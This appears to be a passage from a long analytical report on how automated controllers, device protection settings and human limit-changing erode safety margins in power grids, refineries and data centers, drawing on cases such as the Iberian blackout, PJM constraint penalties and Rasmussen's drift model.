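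BMWi reports that another 27 GW of German wind, biomass and other plants would have shut off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. ENTSO-E concluded in 2014 that no more than 4,500 MW of output across continental Europe, equivalent to about 6,000 MW of installed capacity, should disconnect at 50.2 Hz. It expected that more than 8,000 MW of capacity would still disconnect at 50.2 Hz even after Germany and Italy had finished their retrofits.

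### Frequency jumps at market intervals

Electricity markets can also make plants act together. Customers' consumption changes smoothly, but companies trade electricity in blocks of time, and many generators change their output when a new block begins. The grid's frequency then jumps, and the reserves have to correct it.

At the end of September 2025, Europe's day-ahead market moved from mainly hourly blocks to 15-minute blocks, which made each step in scheduled generation smaller. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the last three months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Time spent at least 75 mHz above the target frequency fell from 2.23 hours to 0.61, and time at least 75 mHz below it fell from 3.49 hours to 1.70. A deviation of 75 mHz uses more than a third of the reserve, so the trading timetable had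 regularly taken up capacity that operators kept for breakdowns.

The reform did not clearly reduce the most extreme deviations, and quarter-hourly jumps became relatively more important. A dip at 22:00 also remained. Böttcher and colleagues think wind turbines may cause it by slowing down to meet night-time noise limits, which begin at that hour in Germany. If so, the dip comes from a fixed rule unrelated to electricity prices. In the other jumps, companies may well have used optimization to decide how much to produce, but the trading timetable made them all change output at the same moment.

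ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* describes small, persistent frequency deviations that pose no threat alone but can become dangerous when they coincide with an outage or a market jump. One such deviation contributed to a larger one on January 10, 2019.

Fast batteries could bring back larger jumps even with 15-minute blocks. Suppose solar output rises steadily by 13 GW over a quarter of an hour, and batteries and electric cars have bought all of it. If they charge at a constant rate equal to the average, their purchases match the solar energy over the 15 minutes, but they draw 6.5 GW more than solar supplies at the start and 6.5 GW less at the end. In *Batteriespeicher für Netz- und Systemdienlichkeit* (2025), the German grid operator 50Hertz uses the same rate of solar change and warns that imbalances of more than 4 GW are possible in some quarter-hours by 2030.

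### Chasing the imbalance price

After trading closes, companies pay or receive an imbalance price for producing more or less than they had scheduled. In markets where this price rises when the grid is short of power, a battery can earn money by discharging then, which also helps the grid. The Belgian learned controllers described earlier traded on such prices, but a single 2 MWh battery is too small to change the grid's balance noticeably.

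Suppose the grid is 300 MW short and the same 100 batteries, now idle, all respond to the high price. They discharge 1,000 MW and create a surplus of 700 MW. The price collapses, so they all switch to charging, which leaves the grid 1,300 MW short. When the price rises again, they switch back. Together the batteries turn a steady shortage of 300 MW into repeated swings of 2,000 MW, although any one of them acting alone would have reduced the shortage.

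If each battery instead had a 30 percent chance of responding, the total would average the required 300 MW and usually fall within about 90 MW of it. But an owner gains nothing by ignoring a profitable price 70 percent of the time.

Learning might solve this or only slow it down. A controller trained when few batteries responded to the price would learn to respond every time. After retraining on the swinging prices, all 100 controllers might learn to hold back, which would leave the original shortage in place and make responding profitable again. If the controllers learned different habits, the number responding could settle at about 30. That variety is less likely if the owners all buy the same software.

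A shared term in the reward would change the learners' incentives, though it might not be enough. The simulated wind-farm controllers described earlier sometimes exceeded their shared load limit, and competing battery owners have no shared limit.

The German operators warn of this risk in their 2026 requirements. They say that batteries tend to act uniformly and that sudden departures from schedule could overload lines in ways operators can no longer manage. They therefore want to limit how far a battery may depart from its schedule after trading closes. The requirements include no measured case of batteries causing such an overload and do not distinguish learned controllers from simpler trading programs.

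### Data centers that leave the grid together

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line several times, which produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of data-center load disappeared from the grid, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

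The data centers had switched themselves to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected anyone. Many were set to leave the grid after a certain number of voltage dips, typically three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment. Staff then had to reconnect the data centers by hand, so this load stayed off the grid for hours.

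Again, these were fixed rules that protected each customer's computers. Waiting for a fourth dip would have put a data center at some risk, while disconnecting did it little harm and passed the disturbance on to the grid. The utility's equipment also followed a fixed rule, and NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the two rules. If the dips had been 31 seconds apart, the third would have come 62 seconds after the first, and a counter set to three in a minute would not have acted. But spacing out the attempts to restore the line would have kept a sound line out of service longer after an ordinary lightning strike.

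A larger event followed two years later. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports the figures for the grid operator PJM, along with preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that left | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | Hours for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

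The load in 2026 disconnected in two steps. Dominion's timeline shows about 3,000 MW disconnecting first. These data centers were responding to low voltage, but their disconnection reduced the power flowing through the lines, which raised the voltage. A minute later, the high voltage caused roughly another 1,100 MW nearby to disconnect.

The grid handled both events. In 2026 PJM brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30. But the amount of load that can disconnect at once is growing, and grid operators don't control the settings that determine when it disconnects. PJM quoted Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, as saying of the data centers, "we feel they are disconnecting too early."

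### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years, and the first in which rising voltage set off a chain of disconnections. A 49-member expert panel published its final report in March 2026 and found no single cause. That day, the grid's shared capacity to absorb reactive power quickly was scarcer than its frequency reserve.

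The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), which analyzes the final report in detail.

1. During the half hour before the collapse, power oscillated across the grid. Operators connected more lines and reduced cross-border exchanges. This stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.
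2. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 MW.
3. At 12:32:57, equipment near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. It had been absorbing 165 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power).
4. At 12:33:16 and 12:33:17, another 727 MW and 928 MW disconnected in the southwest and elsewhere.
5. At 12:33:19 the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the remaining alternating-current links to France and Morocco opened.

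Step 2 raised the voltage because of a fixed rule. Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a constant power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output, whatever the local voltage. For a plant with a power factor of 0.98 that absorbs reactive power,

reactive power absorbed = 0.203 × output

so a cut of 500 MW removed about 100 MVAr of absorption just when the grid needed more. Each later trip removed more absorption, which raised the voltage at other plants and caused further trips.

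The three groups of trips add up to 2,010 MW, less than the 3,000 MW that Europe's frequency reserve can replace. The reserve could not stop the collapse because it does not control voltage in southern Spain. The automatic scheme that disconnects customers when the frequency falls did not help either, and removing load can raise voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe.

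Spain had unused means of lowering the voltage. Shunt reactors do this by absorbing reactive power, but at 12:32 only 58 percent of their capacity was connected. Operators switched them by hand, which took too long. Conventional power stations were also supposed to help, but some did not follow the requirements. ENTSO-E notes that those requirements did not say how quickly a station had to respond, and that failing to meet them had no economic consequence. Station owners therefore had little financial reason to provide the voltage control that the whole grid depended on.

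The plants that disconnected were tripped by their own protection systems, some of which had settings that did not match grid requirements. Near Granada, the main grid was at 417.9 kV just before the trip, well below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. Protection systems often measured the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it could be too high while the main grid's voltage was still acceptable. Some of the plants that cut their output may have been responding to prices, but neither ENTSO-E's briefing nor Albustami and Taha attribute any part of the collapse to a learned controller.

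People disagree about how long the margin had been thin. Agora Energiewende, a think tank, argues that Spain's stability margins had eroded over time without anyone addressing it. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points to repeated overvoltages in earlier years, and says that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. It also counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which paid for the review, have an interest in directing attention to the grid operator. The evidence for a thin margin that day is stronger than the evidence for a steady decline, which would take comparable measurements from many years to establish.

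### Ramps in Spain after the blackout

Sudden voltage changes returned to the Spanish grid in September 2025. The grid operator blamed them largely on abrupt schedule changes, especially at renewable plants, which can change output within seconds. According to *Resolución por la que se modifican temporalmente varios procedimientos de operación eléctricos* (2025), issued by the energy regulator CNMC, the operator said that plants had become more active in several markets at once. It added that large simultaneous changes had become more likely because of new European platforms for balancing energy and quarter-hour trading, which had begun in the intraday market in March.

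The move to shorter trading blocks reduced frequency deviations across Europe but, according to the operator, contributed to voltage swings in Spain. Both effects can occur together because frequency depends on the total across the continent, while voltage depends on what the plants in one area do. The day-ahead reform itself cannot explain the September swings because it took effect only on October 1.

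On that day, the operator ordered renewable and some other plants to change their output along set ramps. The regulator added temporary measures on October 20. By January the operator reported smaller voltage swings and no detectable increase in costs to consumers, according to CNMC (2026). This is the best field evidence cited here that ramps help, but weaker winter sun, higher demand and the operator's other measures, introduced at the same time, could also have contributed.

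### Ways to protect a shared reserve

Ramp limits are simple and work whether a device learns, optimizes or follows a timer. ENTSO-E (2019) asked companies whether they would make fast plants ramp over five minutes or more. The German utilities' association, BDEW (2020), objected to ramping rules as an intervention in the market and asked for a clearer explanation of why deviations had grown.

Ramp limits cost battery owners money. A battery that takes 10 minutes to swing from −10 to +10 MW delivers 1.67 MWh less than one that switches instantly. If energy is worth $60 per MWh more now than later, the owner loses $100. 50Hertz proposes correcting the settlement so that owners whose batteries follow the required ramp do not also pay for missing their schedules. Ramp limits must also exempt batteries that provide frequency reserves, because operators pay for their fast response. The German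 requirements allow separate rules for these batteries.

Random delays suit devices whose owners don't care about the exact minute they start. If 100,000 electric cars with 7 kW chargers start when a cheap tariff begins at midnight, they add 700 MW at once. A random delay of up to half an hour spreads the increase out to about 23 MW a minute, and the cars still finish charging well before morning.

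Charging for sudden changes could let the owners with the most to gain act first. In the battery example, switching instantly is worth $100 for a 20 MW change, or $5 per MW. Suppose the grid charges nothing while the combined change is below 1,000 MW, then raises the charge evenly to $10 per MW at 2,000 MW. The charge reaches $5 at 1,500 MW, so 75 batteries switch at once and 25 ramp. But if the energy is worth over $120 more per MWh, all 100 switch at once and pay. As with battery wear, a price alone is not enough, so a reserve that prevents blackouts also needs a firm limit.

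Connection rules can set such limits, but they take years to introduce. NERC is due to submit its first standard for large computing loads by December 31, 2026. Wharton expects it to cover connection requirements and the data operators need for modeling. Minimum rules for staying connected through a voltage dip would follow in 2027, three years after the first Virginia event.

A central coordinator can check the total, which no single device measures. Albustami and Taha built a program that predicts whether the next disturbance will trip plants on high voltage, using the voltage that each plant's own protection measures. In simulations, including a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to further trips within the protection's response time. However, it requires the protection settings, and even investigators had limited data on some plants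 after the blackout.

Operators also have to watch where the reserve is. Germany buys about 2 GW of the reserve that takes over after the first automatic response. According to the German requirements, a few large batteries close together could win most of this reserve, and the nearby lines may not have enough capacity to carry the power when the rest of the country needs it. The operators therefore want to cap how much reserve each connection point may provide.

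## Feed rates and power lines: when people raise the limits

People choose the firm limits that protect a power grid or a plant, and they can later change them. If they keep raising a limit, a controller that never breaks it still brings the plant closer to harm, while its log shows full compliance. Google planned to widen the boundaries of its cooling program, and engineers relaxed some of the constraints on the two chiller plants, but neither team published how far the limits moved. Examples from a refinery and the US electricity markets show more clearly who changes limits and why.

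### A weekly feed target at a catalytic cracker

In an article in PTQ (2022), Hwang and Mukund describe how a refinery ran a catalytic cracker before it installed a learned controller. The unit processed 90,000 to 105,000 barrels a day under a conventional predictive controller, and staff repeated the same cycle every week:

1. The planning and economics team ran a linear program and chose between more feed and higher conversion, which means turning more of each barrel into lighter products. The program usually favored feed.
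2. The team set a target for total feed. Operations staff slowly raised the controller's upper limit on feed until the unit reached it.
3. The controller pushed the feed up to its new limit. It also added heavy residue until the regenerator, the vessel that burns carbon off the catalyst, reached its temperature limit.
4. Process engineers and operators adjusted the reactor temperature range and the feed sources by hand to keep valves and a gas compressor within their limits.

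According to Digital Refining's *Overcoming constraints to maximise FCCU feed rates*, refineries usually run catalytic crackers at the highest feed rate their equipment allows. If the gas compressor is at capacity, staff can lower conversion so that each barrel makes less gas, then add feed until the compressor reaches capacity again.

This cycle can happen even when everyone is careful. The planners look for the most profitable plan, using a program that models the unit's limits in less detail than the controller does. Process engineers look after the unit's limits, including some that no instrument measures. Control engineers automate the orders they receive. Operators put safe, steady running ahead of the week's orders, so they are the most likely to object, but they need a reason to refuse an increase that looks harmless.

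A small increase nearly always looks harmless. Suppose staff raise the feed limit from 95,000 to 100,000 barrels a day in ten daily steps of 500. The compressor starts with 5 percent spare capacity, and each step uses half a percentage point. About once every 60 days, a change in the feed produces enough extra gas to need 3 points of spare capacity.

| Feed limit (barrels a day) | Spare compressor capacity | Enough for the extra gas? |
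|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 5 points | Yes |
| 97,000 (step 4) | 3 points | Just enough |
| 97,500 (step 5) | 2.5 points | No |
| 100,000 (step 10) | 0 | No |

From the fifth step on, the compressor can't handle the extra gas. But there is about a 90 percent chance that none arrives during those six days, so staff will probably reach the target without trouble and conclude that every step was safe, even though each daily trial tested the new limit only against that day's conditions. If the unit then stays at 100,000 barrels, the extra gas will arrive about six times a year.

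Fouling makes this worse because it uses up capacity even when the feed limit stays the same. The cracker in the article was fouling unusually fast, so the limits on other equipment were tightening while its staff were raising the feed.

The account is weak evidence of danger. Hwang and Mukund manage products and marketing at Imubit, which sells the controller that replaced this routine, and they object to the routine because it lost money. They report no accident and don't say how far the feed limit moved. The feed limit is also an operating limit, set some way below the point of harm, and the regenerator and valves kept their own limits. According to PTQ, operators and engineers also changed the controller's ranges to stay conservatively within the operating limits, which resembles the clamping found at other refineries. Still, a company selling a better optimizer has no obvious reason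 to invent the claim that staff raised the limit to meet a production target.

### What a power line's limit costs

The software that runs an electricity market puts an explicit price on breaking a limit. Every few minutes, it searches for the cheapest set of power stations that can meet demand without overloading a line. Grid Strategies' *Transmission Congestion for 2024* explains that when a line reaches its limit, the grid operator has to use more expensive generation on the side of the line where power is short.

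Keeping the flow on a power line within its limit is sometimes extremely expensive. The transmission constraint penalty factor sets the maximum price of doing so "before allowing flows to exceed" the limit, according to FERC (2019), the US energy regulator. PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors* sets the default for most lines in its real-time market at $2,000 per MWh.

A generator's price matters less here than the cost of the relief it gives the line. Leaving out energy losses and other congested lines, the formula in PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor Manual 11 Revisions* (2023) reduces to

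cost of relief = (generator's cost − energy price) / relief per MW generated

Suppose a line has a limit of 1,000 MW and would carry 1,030 MW if nobody intervened. Energy elsewhere costs $40 per MWh, and three generators could help reduce the flow.

| Generator | Its cost per MWh | Relief per MW generated | Cost of relief per MWh | Relief available | Used at a $2,000 penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
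| A | $140 | 0.5 MW | $200 | 20 MW | Yes |
| B | $240 | 0.2 MW | $1,000 | 5 MW | Yes |
| C | $240 | 0.05 MW | $4,000 | 5 MW | No |

Generators A and B reduce the flow to 1,005 MW. Removing the last 5 MW would require generator C, which costs $4,000 per MWh of relief. That is twice the $2,000 penalty, so the software leaves the line 5 MW over its limit, and the congestion price equals the penalty. If each extra megawatt a customer uses adds half a megawatt to the line, that customer pays 40 + 0.5 × 2,000 = $1,040 per MWh.

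PJM's software used to handle such violations by raising the limit. PJM's *Executive Summary for Package A* (2018) calls this "constraint relaxation logic" and acknowledges that it made prices misrepresent market conditions. In the example, the software would raise the limit to about 1,005 MW and solve the problem again. Generator B would then set the price of relief at $1,000, and the same customer would pay $540. The line carries 1,005 MW in both cases, but after the relaxation the price no longer reflects that the flow exceeds the original limit. According to Justia's summary of the appeals court case *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC* (2023), the penalty is meant to encourage investment that relieves the congestion.

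Under PJM's current rules, the penalty can set the real-time price, but PJM and a neighboring grid operator can still agree to use the relaxation on lines they manage jointly.

People can also weaken a limit by lowering its penalty. In the day-ahead market, where PJM plans the next day's generation, the default penalty is $30,000, so the software would use generator C. Between November 2022 and January 2026, PJM (2026) posted nine notices that reduced this penalty to $2,000 for a total of 23 constraints. With the lower penalty, the plan would leave the line 5 MW over its limit. PJM said each time that it lowered the penalty because a valid market solution was difficult to reach with these constraints. The change affects the plan rather than the actual flow, and operators still have to manage the line the next day.

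### Operators who lower the limits

Most of the violations that PJM's real-time software records are of limits that PJM itself has tightened. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, found in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that in 83 percent of the intervals with a violated line constraint, the limit in the software was below the line's actual limit. The average reduction was 5.1 percent. In the example, operators would enter 949 MW instead of 1,000 MW. If the software then let the flow reach 954 MW, it would record a violation and charge the $2,000 penalty while the line was still 46 MW below its actual limit.

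This margin is expensive. Monitoring Analytics calculates that penalties added $4.58 billion, or $5.65 per MWh, to the cost of electricity in PJM's real-time market in 2025. They would have added $0.03 per MWh if the software had used the actual limits and everything else had stayed the same. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to stop letting its operators reduce the limits at their discretion.

PJM (2025) had already rejected a similar analysis of the previous year's prices. PJM argues that operators need the reductions because generators respond late or incompletely, wind and solar output changes quickly, and demand sometimes shifts unexpectedly. It also objects that the monitor did not rerun the dispatch software, and that even a rerun would not show how generators would have responded to different instructions. This last objection has some force, since a generator that raises its output when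 the price of relief is $2,000 might raise it less if the price were lower.

The disagreement is about the size of the reduction, so measurements could help settle it. If actual flows often exceed the limit in the software by 5 percent, the line needs most of the reduction, but if they rarely exceed it by more than 1 percent, much of the reduction is unnecessary. PJM could publish that comparison for each line.

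Pressure to give up the margin is growing because the margin keeps getting more expensive. Monitoring Analytics' *2024 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2025) estimates that penalties contributed $1.62 per MWh to prices in 2023 and $3.01 in 2024. Their contribution reached $5.65 in 2025. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) attributes $9.73 of the $35.37 rise in prices between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 to penalties. So far PJM's operators have kept the practice. Unlike a refinery's planners, they work for an organization that is held responsible for a blackout, while customers pay for the margin.

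Some limits do not protect equipment. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, limits the power it transfers between its northern and southern regions. *IMM Quarterly Report Summer 2025* (2025), by MISO's market monitor, Potomac Economics, describes this limit as contractual rather than physical. It recommends changing how the software prices this limit and a related reserve constraint, within the contract's terms, and estimates that the changes would have cut market costs in the Midwest by $515 million. Loosening such a limit uses up little or no safety margin, so the first step in assessing any limit is to find out what it protects.

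### Ratings that follow the weather

A power line's limit depends on temperature because current heats the wires. Hot wires stretch and sag toward the ground, and prolonged overheating weakens them. Cold air carries away more heat, so the same line can safely carry more power in winter. A fixed rating has to assume an air temperature, usually a high one for safety.

Order 881, which FERC issued in December 2021, replaces this assumption with a calculation. Fernandez (2025) explains in *FERC Order 881 Markets Implementation Update and Extension Request* that grid operators must use ratings adjusted for air temperature and calculated for every hour of the next ten days, with separate sets for day and night. For periods further ahead, up to a year, they must use at least four seasonal ratings.

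A simplified line shows the effect. Suppose its wires may reach 75 °C, and carrying 1,000 MW heats them to 40 degrees above the air temperature. If the heating rises with the square of the power, and wind and sun stay the same, the limit at air temperature T is

limit = 1,000 · √((75 − T)/40)

A fixed limit of 1,000 MW is then exactly right at 35 °C.

| Air temperature | Wire temperature at the fixed limit of 1,000 MW | Weather-adjusted limit |
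|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 40 °C | 1,369 MW |
| 15 °C | 55 °C | 1,225 MW |
| 35 °C | 75 °C | 1,000 MW |
| 42 °C | 82 °C | 908 MW |

The adjusted rating raises the limit in cool weather but lowers it in a heat wave, when the fixed rating would have let the wires overheat. The cracker's feed limit, by contrast, was raised to meet the week's target, which would have been a reason to raise it however little spare capacity the compressor had.

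The calculation still uses up a margin. On a 15 °C day, the fixed limit kept the wires at least 20 degrees below their maximum temperature, though nobody had planned that margin for that day. If the forecast is 15 °C but the air is 20 °C, a line carrying 1,225 MW reaches 80 °C, which is too hot, while one carrying 1,000 MW reaches only 60 °C. Grid operators therefore need to replace part of the accidental margin with a deliberate allowance for forecast errors.

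Wind cools power lines, so how much power they can safely carry also depends on the wind. Energy Central reports that PJM began adopting weather-adjusted ratings in March 2026, and that these ratings don't account for real-time wind. A study by Gridraven, which sells software that does, found that PJM's congested lines had an average of 14 percent unused capacity. The average doesn't show calm hours, when a line may have less capacity than its rating assumes.

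The savings can be large. In the autumn of 2025, some line owners in the northern part of MISO kept their summer ratings until as late as December 1. According to Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025* (2026), one line caused $63 million in congestion costs between October 1 and December 1, and changing its rating earlier would have avoided nearly all of them. MISO's software made temperature adjustments to fewer than 20 percent of the limits that were restricting power flows.

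Yet the rules are taking years to put into practice. New York's grid operator asked to extend the original July 2025 deadline to as late as December 31, 2028, according to FERC (2024). The operator said it needed the time to upgrade hardware and software. MISO later requested the same date, according to FERC. RTO Insider's *ER25-410* reports a 17-month delay in New England. A refinery can raise a feed limit in one shift, partly because it doesn't first have to build a way to measure the result.

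### How strong the evidence of pressure is

Accident investigations give the clearest examples of people stretching limits to save money. The greasing interval on the Alaska Airlines jet grew in small steps, like the feed limit in the example, but it was part of a maintenance schedule and did not involve a controller.

The cracker has both a controller and a production target, but its feed limit was neither an alarm nor a safe operating limit. PJM's lowered line limits show that people can also resist economic pressure for years. These cases make it plausible that production pressure leads people to loosen the limits around optimizing controllers, but they don't show how often this happens or whether it extends to the limits that prevent accidents.

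If a refinery's control system logs each change to a limit, an engineer could check whether production pressure or engineering drives the changes by comparing a year of them with the weekly production targets. If production pressure drives them, increases should cluster in weeks when the target was above the existing limit, and many should remain after the target falls. If engineering drives them, they should follow repairs, tests or new calculations. The log would also show how often operators tightened a limit and how long the tighter limit lasted.

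### Rules for changing a limit

A reviewer needs to know who changed a limit, why, and when the change ends. The system should also have an outer limit that the people running the controller cannot edit. The cases differ widely in how many of these safeguards they have.

| Change | Who is responsible | Reason | When it ends | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher feed limit at the cracker | Planners set the target, operations staff move the limit | Weekly economics | Not reported | Limits on other equipment |
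| Lower day-ahead penalties at PJM | PJM | The same sentence in all nine notices | "Until further notice" | Not stated in the notices |
| Lower line limits in PJM's real-time software | PJM's operators | Reliability | At operators' discretion | The line owner's rating |
| Weather-adjusted rating | Line owner | Air temperature | Recalculated every hour | Maximum wire temperature |

A responsible person must be able to explain the change later. PJM's rules require it to post any change to a default penalty as soon as practicable. The notices are dated but don't include anyone's name.

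A reason for raising a limit is useful if somebody else can check it. PJM recorded in a notice on its *Markets & Operations* page that the utility DPL had supplied new ratings for several pieces of equipment on November 17, 2023, after inspecting its system. An engineer can ask to see the inspection results. A reason such as "to meet the feed target" explains why somebody wanted a higher limit but doesn't show that the unit can withstand it.

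In a list published by AFPM, the US refiners' trade association, Hutchinson of the technology company Axens sets out what to check when a refinery unit's rate goes up. The list includes vibration in pipes and heater tubes, corrosion rates, inspection schedules, safe operating limits, interlocks, alarms and operating procedures. Staff need to calculate what the equipment can withstand before they raise the alarm and interlock settings. If they raise the settings simply to stop the alarms and interlocks from activating at the new rate, every limit moves closer to the point where harm occurs.

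Such a review takes time, so companies tend to reserve it for large changes, and an increase made in ten small steps can escape review. In the cracker example, a rule that requires a review for any single increase above 1,000 barrels would never apply. A rule that limits the total increase since the last review to 2,000 barrels would stop the staff after the fourth step, while the compressor still had just enough capacity for the extra gas.

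When a changed limit has an expiry date, the old limit returns unless somebody argues for keeping the new one. That suits a raised limit, because if everyone forgets about it, the safer limit returns. For a tightened limit, a calendar date could remove protection before anyone has fixed the problem. PJM handled this well when it increased one of its reserve requirements by 30 percent in May 2023 because generators had responded too slowly in emergencies. It will consider reducing the increase only after at least five consecutive events in which generators respond adequately within ten minutes. The market monitor wants PJM to remove the increase now, but both sides know the condition PJM has set.

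An exception can also end when a specific event occurs. While a line to Virginia's Northern Neck peninsula is out of service for rebuilding, PJM's rules replace the usual penalty with a software limit set so that prices reflect the generators' own offers. This exception ends when the line's owner confirms that the rebuild is complete and PJM lists this publicly.

The outer limit works best when it is controlled by someone who gains nothing from raising it. PJM's operators can tighten a line's limit in the software, but PJM describes these adjustments as separate from the ratings that the line owners supply. A refinery could divide the work similarly by letting operators edit the controller's limits only within a range that engineers set. This would prevent a hurried change beyond that range during a night shift. It would protect less if the engineers had to meet the same feed target, so the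 refinery's inspection or safety staff should have to approve any change to the range.

Software now determines the air temperatures used in weather-adjusted ratings, a job operators used to do, but operators can still override it (PJM, 2025). The override is useful when, for example, an operator knows that a weather station has failed. But entering a temperature 10 degrees too low would raise the limit of the line in the example from 1,000 to 1,118 MW without changing the rating formula or the maximum wire temperature. Overrides therefore need to be recorded and to expire in the same way as any other change to a limit.

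## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far Rasmussen's model fits

A comparison of the cases has to keep movement of the plant apart from movement of its limit. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, does this for software that repeats a request when it gets no answer. Retries rescue some requests but add work. If r is the share of attempts that are retries and ρ is the highest share engineers allow, then

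change in margin = change in ρ − change in r

In two of Krasnovsky's test runs, retries made up 16.67 percent of attempts, and the limit was 50 percent. The margin was 33.33 percentage points in both, but the retry share had just fallen to 16.67 percent in one run and risen to it in the other. Lowering the limit to 20 percent then cut the margin to 3.33 points, although the software was running exactly as before. These limits are administrative, and Krasnovsky has not established that crossing one makes a service fail. The table has a separate column for each kind of movement.

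| Case | What people or programs optimized | Limits | Did operation move toward a limit? | Did the limit move? | Protection outside the optimizer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated controllers | Energy, money or output | Penalties, averages, probabilities, filters | Yes, with weak penalties or no back-off | No | Usually not simulated | Strong on mechanism, weak on working plants |
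| Refinery predictive control | Profit | Ranges set by engineers and operators | Yes, unless operators clamped it | In both directions | Alarms, trips, relief valves | Decades of use, few measured distances |
| Butadiene column, Yokkaichi | Waste-heat use, level, quality | Fixed rules, values unpublished | Unknown | Not reported | Alarms, interlocks, emergency shutdown | Supplier and customer accounts |
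| Google's 2018 cooling program | Cooling energy | Operators' limits | Unpublished | Google planned to widen the range | Site checks, backup rules | Company accounts |
| Data center in China | Air-handler energy, with a temperature penalty | 25 °C in the cold aisle | No, slightly away in one comparison | Not reported | Not described | Over 2,000 hours of operation |
| Two commercial buildings | Chiller-plant energy | 83 constraints | Probably, for supply water | Engineers relaxed some | Building system's checks, old controller | Alternating-day tests, distances unpublished |
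| Server-room setpoints | Electricity and building costs | ASHRAE ranges | Yes, over about a decade | Recommended maximum stayed at 27 °C | Servers' own shutdown | Good on wear, thin on cooling failures |
| Grid batteries | Trading income | Power ratings, cycle caps | Faster wear when nothing priced it | Varies by contract | Little against slow wear | Mostly simulation |
| Shared grid reserves | Each owner's income or equipment | Device settings, connection rules | Yes, for the shared reserve | Spain added ramp limits | Automatic disconnection of customers | Detailed event reports, mostly about fixed rules |
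| PJM's power lines | Cost of supply | Line limits with a penalty | Yes, on congested lines | Operators often lowered it | Line owners' separate ratings | Market data, with a dispute over what they mean |

The objective in every case includes money, energy or a close substitute. Very few objectives reward distance from a limit. The Chinese data center's objective does so through a temperature penalty, and that data center is the only working plant in the table where measurements showed a move away from the limit. One case can't show that the penalty caused this, especially since the controller's training also favored the cautious actions in the old records.

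The cases differ most in who suffers when a margin is too small. It may be a battery's owner, a data center's customers or a refinery's staff, so the battery owner's willingness to wear out equipment is a poor guide for the refinery.

### Cost, effort and the boundary of harm

The pressure away from economic failure is the easiest of Rasmussen's pressures to find in these cases, because engineers write it into the objective. They can measure it with the multiplier on a limit, whereas a department under pressure to save money has no such figure.

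The pressure to reduce effort acts on the people who work with the controller. It led Google's operators to ask for the controller to take direct control, and it may lead a busy refinery shift to leave clamped limits in place. In Rasmussen's diagram, saving effort, like saving money, pushes work toward the boundary of acceptable performance. When people work with a controller, saving effort can push toward that boundary or away from it. Handing over control lets the optimizer run at the limits, but clamping often keeps the plant away from them until somebody removes the clamp.

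Staff don't know exactly where harm begins, and the controller can't calculate it. In *Going solid*, a paper on hospital safety, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) distinguish the boundary where accidents happen from a "marginal boundary" inside it, which is the limit of what an organization accepts. They point out that only accidents show unambiguously where the outer boundary is. A controller's constraint corresponds to the marginal boundary. The program can calculate very precisely how close the system is to that constraint, but not how far the constraint is from the point where accidents happen.

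Cook and Rasmussen also give a hospital example of how one person's safe limit depends on what others are doing. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse found that the recovery room had no space for the patient. A patient there needed an intensive-care bed, but the person in that bed was ready for an ordinary ward, where the bed was still occupied by someone waiting for a relative to drive him home. The hospital had filled its beds so efficiently that a late ride home could delay surgery, and it stayed this full for about five weeks.

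The phrase "going solid" comes from nuclear power, where it describes a boiler that has filled with water and suddenly becomes hard to control. Power grids most resemble the hospital, because many batteries share a reserve that none of them measures. The analogy is weaker for a single chiller plant, whose controller has readings from most of the machines it affects.

### Where a controller differs from a workforce

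The diagram in Rasmussen's paper represents the ways people can choose to do their work, according to cost, effort, the risk of failure and even the pleasure of trying something new. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) remarks that it can look like a map of a plant's condition. A controller does not get tired or negotiate easier targets with a supervisor, and its choices depend only on its objective, its limits and whatever exploration its designers allow.

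The controller's limits are also on a list that an engineer can read. Rasmussen found that the criteria people use at work are often implicit and hard to state. Engineers face this difficulty when they first install a controller, as the building managers did when they tried to write their knowledge as inequalities. If people used to protect something out of habit and nobody puts it on the list, it loses that protection when the controller takes over.

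The timing also differs. People in Rasmussen's account migrate gradually, while an optimizer can reach a limit within a day and then stops there, which looks like a step on a chart. If the margin keeps shrinking for years afterward, the likely causes are people moving the limit, equipment wear, sensors drifting out of calibration, or retraining on the controller's own data.

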